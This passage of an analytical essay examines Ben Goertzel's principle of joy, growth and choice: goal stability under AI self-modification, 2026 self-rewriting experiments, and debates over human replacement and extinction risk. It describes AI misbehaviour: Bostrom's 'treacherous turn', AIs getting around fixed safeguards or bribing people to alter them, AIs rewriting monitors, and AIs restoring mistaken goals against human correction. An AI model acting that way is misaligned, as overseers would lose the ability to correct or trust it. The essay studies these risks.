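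This works only if the AI can tell what an edit will do. Suppose each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the goal without the AI noticing. After 1,000 rewrites, the chance that the goal is still intact is about 37%. If the risk is 0.01% per rewrite, that chance is about 90%. An abstract value would therefore have a large advantage if it were even slightly easier to copy correctly, but it may not be. It is much easier for an AI to check that a new version of itself still looks after the garden than to check that it still has the right idea of joy.

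An AI also needs to understand a goal to preserve it. If it isn't sure what joy is, it can't tell whether a new theory of joy corrects the old one or describes something else. This problem is worse for abstract values unless they are also precisely defined, as growth nearly is.

Abstract values help most when an AI's concepts change. If people upload their minds or redesign their bodies, an AI with a rule to protect humans has to decide who still counts as human. The idea of a pattern doesn't depend on biology, so it should be easier to apply after such changes. Goertzel accepted that the meaning of his values would change somewhat. He expected joy, growth and choice to start out grounded in human concepts and feelings, and to gain "other, related groundings" during a Transcension.

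A broad principle can also seem to survive just because more value systems satisfy it. Suppose self-modification leaves each AI with one of 100 possible value systems at random. Forty of them promote joy, growth and choice in some form, and two of those forty also protect humans. The broad principle survives in 40% of cases and the protection of humans in 2%, although self-modification did nothing to preserve either. Builders who chose the broad principle for its higher survival rate would still have only a 2% chance of an AI that protected humans.

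Much of the disagreement is about how many of its own changes an AI chooses. Yudkowsky's argument applies to changes that the AI considers and then accepts or rejects. Goertzel thought of an AGI as a self-organising system, which might reinterpret the terms of a rule without deciding to. The AI would not compare such a change with its goal, so the goal could not prevent it.

### A parent for a self-modifying AI

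Goertzel later tried to treat the problem mathematically. In August 2008 he announced a paper on "goal drift" (Goertzel, 2008) and warned readers that its equations proved nothing. Two years later, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (Goertzel, 2010) described a design for a "steadfast" AI, which would keep the same goals while it became far more intelligent. A Chinese friend had joked that such an AI needed a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and nag it about its original goals, and Goertzel realised that his design already included something that played this role.

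A program called the Goal Evaluator sits outside the AI and scores possible futures by how well they fulfil the goal. Inside the AI, a Searcher looks for new programs to run, and a Predictor estimates which futures each program would lead to. A fixed Metaprogram then installs the program with the best expected score. The Metaprogram can also replace the Searcher and the Predictor with better versions, and a fixed Tester checks each new Predictor against records of the past.

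*GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) presents a goal-oriented learning meta-architecture that developers could wrap around various AGI systems. Goertzel offered an "informal but careful argument", still short of a proof, that such a system might keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. He conjectured that if the goal included keeping the system's overall structure, the AI would keep it while pursuing the rest of the goal, assuming that the Goal Evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He got partway through a proof before other work interrupted him.

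The 2010 design doesn't favour abstract goals. The Goal Evaluator could score futures by the state of one garden, probably more reliably than it could score them by joy. Goertzel said that the problem of keeping a goal isn't really about the goal's content. He came to think that keeping a formally defined goal was probably not that hard if the AI accepted some limits on self-modification. He thought it was much harder to preserve a goal's "spirit" while updating it as the world changed.

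### Goals about how goals change

By December 2024, Goertzel had given up on designing an AI with parts it couldn't change. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) argued that an advanced AI would find ways around such parts, or persuade or bribe someone to change them. He also doubted that one AI could guard another. Both objections apply to his own 2010 design, which relied on a fixed Metaprogram and an outside evaluator.

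His alternative was to give the AI a "metagoal", a goal about how its other goals may change. In the simplest version, each change must be smaller than the one before it by a fixed factor:

*d*(*G*(*t* + *N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* × *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t* − *N*)), with *c* less than 1

Here *G*(*t*) is the set of goals at time *t*, *N* is the interval between comparisons, and *d* measures how different two sets of goals are. If the first change is 8 and *c* is 0.5, the next must be smaller than 4, the one after that smaller than 2, and so on, so the goals always stay less than 16 from where they started. If *c* is 0.9 instead, the limit is 80. The metagoal therefore makes the goals settle, but they may settle far from the original ones if the first change is large or *c* is close to 1.

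Goertzel based his argument on the contraction mapping theorem. Under this theorem, if a process brings any two points closer together by a fixed factor each time, repeating it leads to the same final point from every start. He argued that an AI with this metagoal would behave in roughly this way on average, and so would approach a single stable pattern of goals and behaviour.

This argument has a gap, because the theorem requires the distance between different AIs to shrink, while the metagoal shrinks the steps that one AI takes. If two AIs start with goals 100 apart and each moves by less than 16, they will still be more than 68 apart at the end. This is good news for anyone who wants to preserve an AI's values. If the theorem did apply, an AI that began with joy, growth and choice would end up in the same state as one that began with paperclips, and the builders' choice of values would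 make no difference in the long run.

The paper sketches its proofs and lists seven ways the argument could fail. For example, the AI might spend too little effort on the metagoal, or the measure of difference might miss something important. Random disturbances from the world would also keep the changes from shrinking to zero. Goertzel expected the goals to keep fluctuating slightly, but many small changes in the same direction could add up.

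In more flexible versions, the AI can also change the metagoal and the measure *d*, if it changes these more and more slowly too. Another kind of metagoal, "moderated goal evolution", only limits how fast the goals change. If they can move by 1 unit a year, they can be 1,000 units from where they started after 1,000 years. Goertzel accepted this and wrote that an AI's basic goals might "evolve radically and unpredictably over time" while it kept to the metagoal. Such a rule would allow joy, growth and choice to all disappear gradually.

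One version of moderated goal evolution also assumes that small changes in an AI's goals usually lead to small changes in its behaviour. Voluntary Joyous Growth may not meet this condition. In the earlier example with three futures, the AI keeps the humans if the weight on choice is 0.76 and replaces them if it is 0.74, so an abstract principle could survive a rewrite almost unchanged and still lead to a very different future.

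### Goals that grow back

Goertzel's most recent approach depends less on controlling deliberate changes. In *Goals That Grow Back*, a post written during the AGI-26 conference, he asks what would happen if someone deleted the sentence that states an AI's goal. If the goal existed only in that sentence, it would be gone. But a person who lost the part of the brain containing the goal of being honest would still have memories of how lies had hurt them, and habits that made lying feel awkward. Goertzel thinks the goal would probably grow back from these. He says that a mind "possesses" a goal if its ordinary processes would rebuild the goal in this way, including the goal's control over behaviour.

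Goertzel compares the safeguards on an AI's deliberate changes to itself to a gate, and the memories and habits from which a goal can regrow to a weave. Even a perfect gate doesn't stop an AI without a weave from slowly losing its values through forgetting and damage, and an AI with only a weave can lose them in one large change that it approves. The post adds the idea of the weave to earlier work on the gate. Yudkowsky's reasoning describes a gate, and so do Goertzel's own 2010 design and 2024 metagoals, which cover only the changes that an AI chooses.

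An AI's values then drift away only if repair fails to keep up. Suppose each round of changes and damage moves an AI 10 units from its goal, and repair then halves the distance. The distance just before each repair is 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, never reaching 20. If repair instead removes only 8 units each time, the AI ends every round 2 units further away, and after 100 rounds it is 200 units from its goal. Each change looks equally harmless in both cases, so Goertzel wants an AI to check the state of its repair process before it accepts a change, and to allow more recovery time before larger ones.

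In this account, a goal's connections to the rest of the mind keep it safe, and Goertzel does not claim in the post that abstract goals have more of these connections. One of his examples of a value an AI might hold is protecting the people it serves, which is close to the value that in 2002 he expected self-modification to overturn. A specific value that an AI has acted on thousands of times might well regrow more easily than an abstract one it has rarely used.

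Goertzel also proposed measuring this by copying an AI into an isolated environment, deleting the statement of a value or some of the memories that support it, and recording how long the value takes to recover. He believed researchers could already do this with his OmegaClaw agents, but so far he had only the mathematics. Running the test on an abstract value and a specific one in the same agent would check the 2004 claim fairly directly, at least as it applies to damage.

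A reader of the post raised the serious objection that the measure registers any movement away from the present goal, whether it is damage or a justified correction. An AI that deeply held a mistaken idea of joy might treat people's attempts to correct that idea as damage and restore the mistake.

### What language models keep when they rewrite their instructions

To test Goertzel's claim fully, researchers would give similar AIs values that differed in little besides how abstract they were. The AIs would then rewrite themselves many times, including the parts that hold their goals, and the researchers would compare which values still controlled the AIs' behaviour. The closest experiments from 2026 each leave out part of this test.

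In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each prompt started empty. The model drafted a version, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it was finished. Stroganov gave the models no goal in some runs, asked them to make themselves happier in others, and asked them to make themselves better in the rest. Each combination of model and goal had three runs, for a total of 54, most with a limit of 20 rewrites.

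Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models. They also lasted through one run that Stroganov extended to 101 versions, in which GPT-4o never stopped rewriting on its own. When GPT-4o was trying to improve itself, about 30% of the distinct words in a typical new prompt were not in the previous one. One rewrite described a "remarkable evolution", but GPT-4o had mainly swapped adjectives and headings, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced". These results roughly match Goertzel's prediction that general values would last while the details around them kept changing.

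But there is a simpler explanation: rewriting a prompt doesn't alter the trained network, so the same network wrote all 101 versions and could put the same values back each time. Since the prompts started empty, the values must have come largely from the models' training. In Goertzel's later terms, the values grew back without a sentence to preserve them, but Stroganov measured only the prompts' text, not the models' behavior, so the results show only that the words grew back. An AI that rewrote its own network could lose whatever was restoring the values.

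The models also differed greatly in how much they changed. The two Claude models stopped on their own in all 18 of their runs, after about three versions on average, while GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 71.6% of its own drafts, compared with 3.6% for GPT-4o. Three versions are a weak test of whether a value lasts, and most of the evidence about long sequences comes from the models that were least critical of their own changes.

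Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, started with four deliberately abstract types of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. They gave a coding agent a short statement of one type and had it improve a program over 15 sessions, with ten runs for each type on each of six tasks. Agents with the openness values, which favoured bold changes over small safe ones, did better overall than agents with no stated values, and agents with the conservation values did worse.

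In the main experiments, the software restored the original statement of values before every session, so the values couldn't drift. When Liang and colleagues let agents revise their values, the differences in performance narrowed, with scores falling for the best-performing values and rising for the worst. This is some evidence against the idea that abstraction alone keeps a value from changing, because the broad statements lost some of their distinctive effect once agents could edit them. But scores are an indirect measure, since an agent might have kept its values and applied them differently. The experiment also had no group with narrow rules for comparison.

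Whether values survive may depend more on outside monitoring than on the kind of value. *SAHOO* (2026) describes a system that improves itself while software tracks how far it has drifted and enforces constraints. Performance rose by between 3.8% and 18.3%, depending on the task type. Measured drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35, below the critical level of 0.44, and the score for keeping to the constraints stayed above 0.987. These results are encouraging for supervising self-improvement, but the paper makes only an implicit comparison with an unmonitored system, so the figures don't show how much the monitoring helped. They also don't show what would happen if the system could rewrite the monitor.

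*Hyperagents* (2026) lets an AI change more. Its agents produce modified versions of themselves and can also modify the procedure for doing so. In the main experiments, however, the researchers wrote the rule for choosing which agents would produce the next generation, and the agents couldn't edit it. Such a fixed rule can keep favouring agents that do well at the assigned task, whatever happens to their other aims. To learn whether a value lasts by itself, researchers would have to let the agents rewrite that rule too and see what they kept choosing.

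## Would humans be left behind?

An AI could keep joy, growth and choice through every rewrite and still create a future with no humans in it. Goertzel was open about this. In his February 2004 essay, he wrote that humanity's time as "Kings of the Earth" was almost inevitably ending. Unless people bombed themselves back to the Stone Age, they would have to share their part of the universe with powerful AIs.

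People often don't separate the factual question of what such an AI would do with humans from the moral question of whether it would be wrong to replace them with happier and more creative minds. Someone can be optimistic about the first question and still disagree with Goertzel about the second.

### What choice gives humans

Goertzel didn't think the human race was likely to continue under Joyous Growth alone, and wrote that people were "basically begging to be transcended". Under the full principle, the AI gives some weight to a person's wish to stay human, but can override it. In the earlier example with three futures, the AI spares the humans only if choice has a weight above 0.75.

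The number of minds matters too. Suppose 8.2 billion humans want to keep the Earth as it is and one AI wants to take it apart. If each mind's choice counts equally, the humans win easily. But the AI may be able to copy itself, and if it makes 100 billion copies that share its wish, the humans have less than 8% of the choices. The builders could tell it to count identical copies as one mind, but it could then make 100 billion slightly different minds, and someone would have to decide how different two minds must be to count separately. The principle includes no rule for this, and the value of growth gives the AI a reason to create new minds anyway.

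In his plan for winning people over, Goertzel admitted that he doubted anyone could guarantee them an ordinary human life after a Transcension. He wrote that a legacy of voluntary joyous growth would be "a lot more important" than whether the human race continued for millions of years. He still urged people to do their best to preserve the freedom to be human.

### A good death for the species

One startling passage in the essay develops the idea that the old gives way to the new. Friedrich Nietzsche thought that most human deaths were pathetic because people don't know when or how to die, and that a mature mind would choose its time and make its death as beautiful as its life. Goertzel applied this to a whole species. He imagined that humanity, having "brilliantly and dangerously obsoleted itself", would recognise that its time had come and end itself gracefully, which he called the "Tao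 of Speciecide".

Goertzel added that he was being "intentionally outrageous" to counterbalance what he saw as too much emphasis on preserving humans. He didn't want the human race to destroy itself for the sake of beauty or to make room for more intelligent beings, and he said he would never act against his own species. But he wrote that he didn't know whether humanity's survival was "best" in a general sense, and described his own wish for it as a very strong personal bias.

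The passage respects choice, at least formally. Goertzel specified that Voluntary Joyous Growth doesn't favour extinguishing beings without their permission, so the species would have to want to die. But only the individual members of a species can give permission. Suppose 99% of people choose to end their lives and the other 82 million refuse. If an AI ends the human race anyway, it kills 82 million people who wanted to live, and if it leaves them alone, the species survives. The good death is therefore voluntary only if everyone agrees, and unanimous agreement would be hard to trust if a superintelligent AI had helped to bring it about.

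Humans might also disappear without anybody dying. *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Chace's account of a podcast interview, describes the choices Goertzel thinks a benign superintelligence could offer. Some people would remain broadly human, free of most of the body's pains. Others would fuse with a "superhuman god-mind", and many would choose something in between. People could switch at will, or make copies of themselves to try several lives at once. The human race might then dwindle because most people preferred to become something else. That outcome would be much easier to reconcile with the value of choice than one in which people died.

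It isn't clear how much of a person would survive such a fusion. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) discusses a dilemma posed by Hugo de Garis. A mind that is part human and part machine must either hold back the machine part or become essentially a machine, with its human part doing perhaps a quadrillionth of the thinking. Goertzel concedes that de Garis has a point, but replies that humans haven't made ants or bacteria obsolete. This is true but not very comforting, since ants have no say in human decisions that affect them.

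### A universe big enough for a little care

Goertzel gave a more practical answer in October 2004. He had just argued that some compassion arises in any universe where patterns tend to persist, but he saw that this would be little consolation to "one of the patterns that happen not to persist". He had little hope that an AI of unlimited power would care more than slightly about humans in particular, so he suggested making sure that slight concern would be enough. If the AI had "a really big universe to play in", it wouldn't need to destroy humans to make room for its own patterns.

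The suggestion is attractive because the Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest would give up almost nothing by sparing it. In 2024, Yudkowsky answered this kind of hope by comparing the AI to Bernard Arnault. The same share of Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky put at $170 billion, is about $77, yet Arnault doesn't give $77 to anyone who asks just because he can afford it. This is a good reply if the AI doesn't care about humans at all. But Goertzel assumed that it would care a little, and a billionaire who cared a little about a stranger might well give them $77.

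Whether an AI that cares slightly about humans would spare them depends on how much it values more resources when it already has plenty. Suppose it values leaving humans alone at 0.01, and each extra Earth's worth of resources adds 1 to its score, however many it has. Sparing humans would then add 0.01 to its score, while taking their planet would add 1, so it would take the planet no matter how much it already had.

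Now suppose each added Earth matters less than the one before, so that the score is the natural logarithm of the number of Earths. With ten Earths, giving one up lowers the score by ln(10/9), or about 0.105, and the AI still takes it. With 1,000 Earths, giving one up lowers the score by only about 0.001, so the AI leaves the humans alone. The AI's choice changes at around 100 Earths.

Goertzel's answer works only in the second case, but his principle fits the first case better. An AI that maximises the total amount of pattern in the universe has no reason to lose interest in adding more when it already has a lot. The weight it gives to human choices is what protects humans from it, and that weight doesn't depend on the size of the universe.

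Growth also uses up nearby resources quickly. Suppose an AI starts with a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and doubles its consumption every year. After ten years it needs all of that sunlight, and about 31 years later it needs the Sun's entire output. After another 37 years it would need the output of about 100 billion stars, roughly a galaxy's worth, but light takes around 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. The AI couldn't reach distant resources fast enough to keep doubling, so nearby ones remain valuable even in an enormous universe. They matter most at the beginning, when the AI needs material to build its first spacecraft.

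Goertzel gives a reason for doubt in the same essay, where he wrote that progress in a finite universe requires "letting old patterns die so that new and better ones may form". Humans are among the old patterns, and the universe is finite in practice for an AI that can't yet leave the solar system.

Six years later, Goertzel (2010) returned to the benefits of abundance in *Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?* He described a world of small city-states that each live as they please, under a central government that stops them from invading one another or imprisoning people. He argued that with enough land, people and resources, no other system could be much better, because the city-states could copy any improvement. With such abundance, a superhuman AI would give up little by leaving people alone, but Goertzel noted that its existence would change the argument,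 because the system would then last only if the AI chose to respect it.

A superintelligence might also go elsewhere. In a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, a podcast host who is much more worried about AI, Goertzel speculated that a superintelligence might discover other minds that humans are too stupid to notice, perhaps inside black holes or at scales smaller than particles. According to Chace, Goertzel thinks a superintelligence would most likely be indifferent to humans. An indifferent AI would be harmless if it left for a black hole, but it would kill everyone if it stayed and took the Sun's energy for itself.

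### From "possible" to "likely"

Goertzel's main complaint about people who expect AI to destroy humanity is that they treat a possible outcome as a likely one. In October 2010, in the post *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel defined the "Scary Idea" as the belief that advanced AGI would very probably end the human race unless its builders had a design they could prove safe. He had looked for a clear argument for it and, finding none, put one together from what people around the institute often said:

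- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unlikely to care about humans.
- Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon lose its respect for them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AI reaches a certain level, and humans could do little to stop it.
- A hard takeoff would probably lead to an AI that doesn't respect humans' right to exist, unless the AI had a provably Friendly design.

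Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and was much less convinced by the others. He thought human values were robust because they had already changed many times and taken many forms. He expected a gradual path to any AI capable of a hard takeoff, which would leave time to study early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers. He worried more about "nasty humans" using early AGI for destruction. He also doubted that a provably safe AGI was feasible, since a proof would rely on a theory of physics that might be wrong and on a precise definition of safety that nobody had.

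The post is firmer about what humans should get than the 2004 essay is. Goertzel hoped to become "a transhuman superbeing" and wanted everyone else to have the chance, but he didn't want anyone forced into it. He wanted the "good old fashioned human race" to continue if some people wished to stay in it.

Goertzel listed Bostrom among the thinkers who didn't accept the Scary Idea, but by 2015 he regarded Bostrom's book as the most rigorous case for it. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. If a disaster kills 99% of people, the survivors may recover, but extinction is permanent. Even a small chance that superintelligence will arrive soon therefore deserves a great deal of attention.

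Bostrom argued that an AI with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. He also argued that many different goals would lead an AI to protect itself and gather resources, because survival and resources are useful for almost any goal. He thought a weak AI might cooperate with its makers until it was strong enough to win and then turn on them, which he called a "treacherous turn".

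Goertzel replied that this argument relies too heavily on what is possible "in principle." The laws of physics also allow someone's head to turn into a three-headed robot chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that. He compared predictions about what a superintelligence would want to a dog's guess that future super-dogs will care mainly about meat, sex and running around. He argued that the minds that matter are the ones humans will build and teach, and that those won't be random.

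Goertzel's reply is partly persuasive. The proportion of possible minds that care about humans is weak evidence about the minds people will make, just as the proportion of possible brick arrangements that are houses is weak evidence about what builders will build. But builders know how to make houses, and Goertzel assumes that AI developers will have similar control over what their systems value, which Bostrom doubts.

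His answer to the treacherous turn was that researchers could look for it in weaker AIs. They might learn a lot from finding one but would learn less from finding none, because an AI that was waiting to become strong enough would behave well in the meantime.

Goertzel also doubted that AIs would be strongly attached to themselves or their goals. He argued that if AIs compete, the winners may be those willing to create powerful successors very different from themselves, since an AI that insists on preserving its identity has fewer designs to choose from. This is a reasonable objection to Bostrom, but it also creates a problem for Goertzel. If AIs that abandon their goals tend to win, they may abandon concern for humans too. Competition would also favour successors that are good at acquiring resources, even if no AI wanted resources for itself.

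Bostrom had also warned that an AI told to make people happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Goertzel thought this problem affected only AIs given an explicit quantity to maximise, and suggested that an AI might instead absorb human values by living among people. But his own principle, "Maximize happiness, growth and choice", also tells an AI to maximise explicit quantities, so if his reply to Bostrom is right, it is a reason not to use the principle in its original form.

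Whether the risk of extinction justifies delaying AGI depends partly on how many people would die during the delay. In 2010 Goertzel turned a critic's accusation around and wrote that people who avoid building beneficial AGI because of speculative fears are "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure her diseases. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Even on the generous assumption that AGI would prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay would save lives overall if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. This counts only people alive now, and including future generations would make extinction much worse.

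Goertzel doesn't think anyone can estimate such chances. When Shapira asked him in 2026 for his probability of doom, he picked π percent because pi is "a very nice number". He meant it as a joke, but a 3.14% chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of about 260 million lives, so even an unlikely risk can justify a long delay.

### Where an AI's concern for others would come from

Yudkowsky did not object to a strange future, but he pointed out in *Value is Fragile* that the cosmopolitan wish to value minds unlike one's own is itself a human attitude. People came to care about strangers, animals and imaginary aliens because of how human minds evolved and cultures developed. A mind with a different history might not care about others in this way, and greater intelligence alone wouldn't make it care. A paperclip-maximising AI could understand that humans enjoy their lives and still have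 no reason to spare them.

If he is right, people can't count on getting a cosmopolitan future by stepping aside. Someone who is happy for AI to inherit the universe still has to make sure that the AIs care about joy, growth and choice.

In October 2025, Goertzel replied to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He agreed that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause human extinction, but objected to concluding from this that "everybody dies". He also objected to treating intelligence as pure optimisation, separate from the experiences and relationships that shape real minds, and repeated his view that a brilliant mind with stupid values was possible in theory but unlikely in practice.

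Goertzel's evidence was that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and earthworms and tend to be warmer and more compassionate. Humans, who are more intelligent still, care about a wider range of creatures. But much of mammals' warmth probably comes from nursing their young and often living in groups, and an AI would have neither history. Humans are also a mixed example, since they run animal sanctuaries but slaughter tens of billions of farm animals a year. If a superintelligence treated humans as humans treat chickens, a few people might do very well, but most would not.

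Goertzel also pointed to language models, whose behaviour developers can influence through training. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach an AI good values, but it isn't evidence that good values come with intelligence, because training could presumably make the same kind of model crueller instead of kinder.

Goertzel accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A commenter pointed out that their book makes a narrower claim, about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Goertzel also thinks that simply scaling up today's language models won't produce a good AGI, so the two sides are closer on this than his essay implies. They disagree about whether another approach could be ready in time and whether people should keep building until then.

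By 2026 Goertzel's position was conditional. He told Shapira that superintelligences would care for humans and other sentient beings by default "if we do it right". He believed he had a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that an AGI with the right design that starts out compassionate will probably stay that way. He had also tried to show that an AGI that starts out nasty would become compassionate, but hadn't convinced himself. He compared building an AGI to raising children, and said it hadn't been that hard to bring up his three children, now adults, to be kind.

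This is a considerable change from October 2004, when he had little hope of an AI caring about humans more than slightly. It also moves him towards Yudkowsky on one important point, because if a nasty AI may stay nasty, its builders have to give it good values and can't rely on the universe to do so. The comparison with children is weaker than it sounds, because children are born with a capacity for compassion that their parents didn't have to design. Goertzel acknowledged this when Shapira raised it, and said that an AGI's designers would have to build in the right motivations as well as bring it up well.

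Shapira mainly argued that powerful agents could come into conflict. Unlike powerful computers, which can work side by side without harming anyone, they "live on the same game board", so one agent's success may prevent another's. Goertzel called this "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe" and doubted that a superintelligence would care about accumulating resources. He said he could outrun his five-year-old daughter and all her friends at freeze tag, but that this hardly summed up what he had achieved in life.

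Goertzel is right that the ability to win a contest doesn't create a wish to compete, but AIs and people can come into conflict over resources without that wish. An AI that values growth needs matter and energy to make new patterns, and people need some of the same matter and energy to live. Goertzel could avoid this conflict by supposing that superintelligences won't value growth in the 2004 sense, but then he would have to give up one of the three values in his principle.

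Other researchers remain much more worried. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, May 2026) reports a warning from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, that machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten humanity with extinction within ten years. In 2015, Goertzel dismissed self-preservation as something humans were projecting onto machines. He most fears the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when national leaders or companies might use AGI against their rivals.

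### Does human survival have special weight?

Even if everyone knew that an AI's successors to humanity would be joyful, free and endlessly creative, people would still disagree about whether it should replace humans. The table compares three of the principles Goertzel described in 2004.

| Future | Joyous Growth | Voluntary Joyous Growth | Human Preservationism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious machines replace humans | Bad | Bad | Bad |
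| Joyful AIs replace humans against their will | Good | Depends on the weight of choice | Bad |
| All humans choose to become something else | Good | Good | Bad |
| Humans remain while joyful AIs spread elsewhere | Good, but could be better | Good | Good |

All three reject the first future, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expects from an AI with the wrong goals. Much of his disagreement with Goertzel is therefore about which future will happen, while the moral disagreement is about the two middle rows.

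The case against giving humans special weight starts from the idea that species matters no more in itself than nationality. If joy matters, it should matter equally in a human, an alien or a machine. Goertzel took this view in his essay. He valued humanity greatly, but not mainly because humans have two legs, two eyes and brains with two hemispheres.

Daniel Faggella, who hosts The Trajectory, has taken the argument further. He uses the term "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should be glad to have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He looks for two main qualities: consciousness, and the ability to keep developing new powers and forms. Faggella thinks a race between companies could easily produce a successor without these qualities, so he doesn't conclude that they should race ahead. His view is close to Joyous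 Growth, since one quality concerns experience and the other concerns growth. Neither requires the successor to respect the choices of the people it succeeds, and Goertzel added choice to address that omission.

A person can reject favouritism towards humans and still oppose replacing them. If a hospital killed a patient to make room for two happier ones, that would be wrong whatever the patient's species. Killing a conscious AI to make room for two happier AIs would be wrong for the same reason. This is a reason not to kill existing individuals, including humans, and it doesn't depend on humans mattering more than other minds. It doesn't require the human race to last forever, and it doesn't rule out people freely choosing to become something else.

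Another defence is that people may reasonably care more about their own kind. A mother who saves her own child from a fire isn't claiming that the child is worth more than the neighbour's. Loyalty to humanity might be similar. It has limits, though, since it would be wrong for the mother to burn down the neighbour's house to keep her child warm. Such loyalty would justify building AI that looks after humans, but probably not cruelty to conscious AIs for minor human benefits.

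De Garis expects this disagreement to end in war. According to a summary posted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the opponents of his Cosmists are "Terrans", who fear that godlike machines might eliminate or marginalise humanity. Goertzel doesn't fully belong to either side, because he wants to build the machines but also wants people to be free to stay human.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres criticised cosmism, the "C" in their acronym, along with six other overlapping movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism. They argued that the values behind the pursuit of AGI have roots in 20th-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition persist among people trying to build AGI. In their view, the promise of a future utopia helps companies concentrate power and avoid responsibility for systems that already harm marginalised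 groups. They urged researchers to stop pursuing AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety.

The historical part of this argument can't by itself show that Goertzel's values are wrong, since good ideas can have bad origins. But Joyous Growth, the version of his principle without choice, does resemble eugenics. It would allow an AI to replace "insufficiently productive" minds, and someone would have to decide which minds those were. Choice is the right kind of protection against this, but it has to be given enough weight.

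The criticism about power is harder to answer, since Goertzel was once glad that a small group could build AGI. By 2015 he had turned against such elitism. His review of Bostrom quotes Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer, who called Bostrom's idea of restricting AGI research to a chosen few "the highway to tyranny". Open development lets more people take part, but most of humanity, including many of those with the most to lose, would still have no say in whether to take the risk.

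In later essays, Torres has called the idea of replacement a form of "pro-extinctionism". Critics have also begun to ask why it appeals to people. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) suggested that the idea spreads because it comforts people who are excited about AI or work on it. They may find it hard to accept that AI could kill everyone, and they can feel better if they come to see humanity's replacement as noble or inevitable. This may well explain some of the enthusiasm, but it doesn't show that the enthusiasts are wrong. They could equally say that people defend human survival because they are afraid to die.

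A more practical objection is that nobody can yet tell whether a successor would be worthy. An AI could describe joy without feeling any, and if humans were already gone, the mistake would be permanent. Even someone who fully accepts Faggella's moral argument therefore has a strong reason to keep humans around, at least until there is a reliable test for consciousness.

Goertzel thought in 2015 that the moral dispute made little difference to what people should do. He distinguished three kinds of goals: personal ones, such as living long enough to benefit from AGI; goals for humanity; and "Cosmist" goals, such as spreading joy and growth through the universe. Whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2300 could determine whether he lives to see it, but it matters much less on the scale of human history. He argued that the human and Cosmist goals largely stop conflicting once people consider only what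 they can realistically do, since both require getting through the next stage of technology without a catastrophe.

This is true for now, and it gives people with very different ideas about the far future a good reason to cooperate. But their agreement would last only until someone could build a successor that really was happier and more creative than humans.
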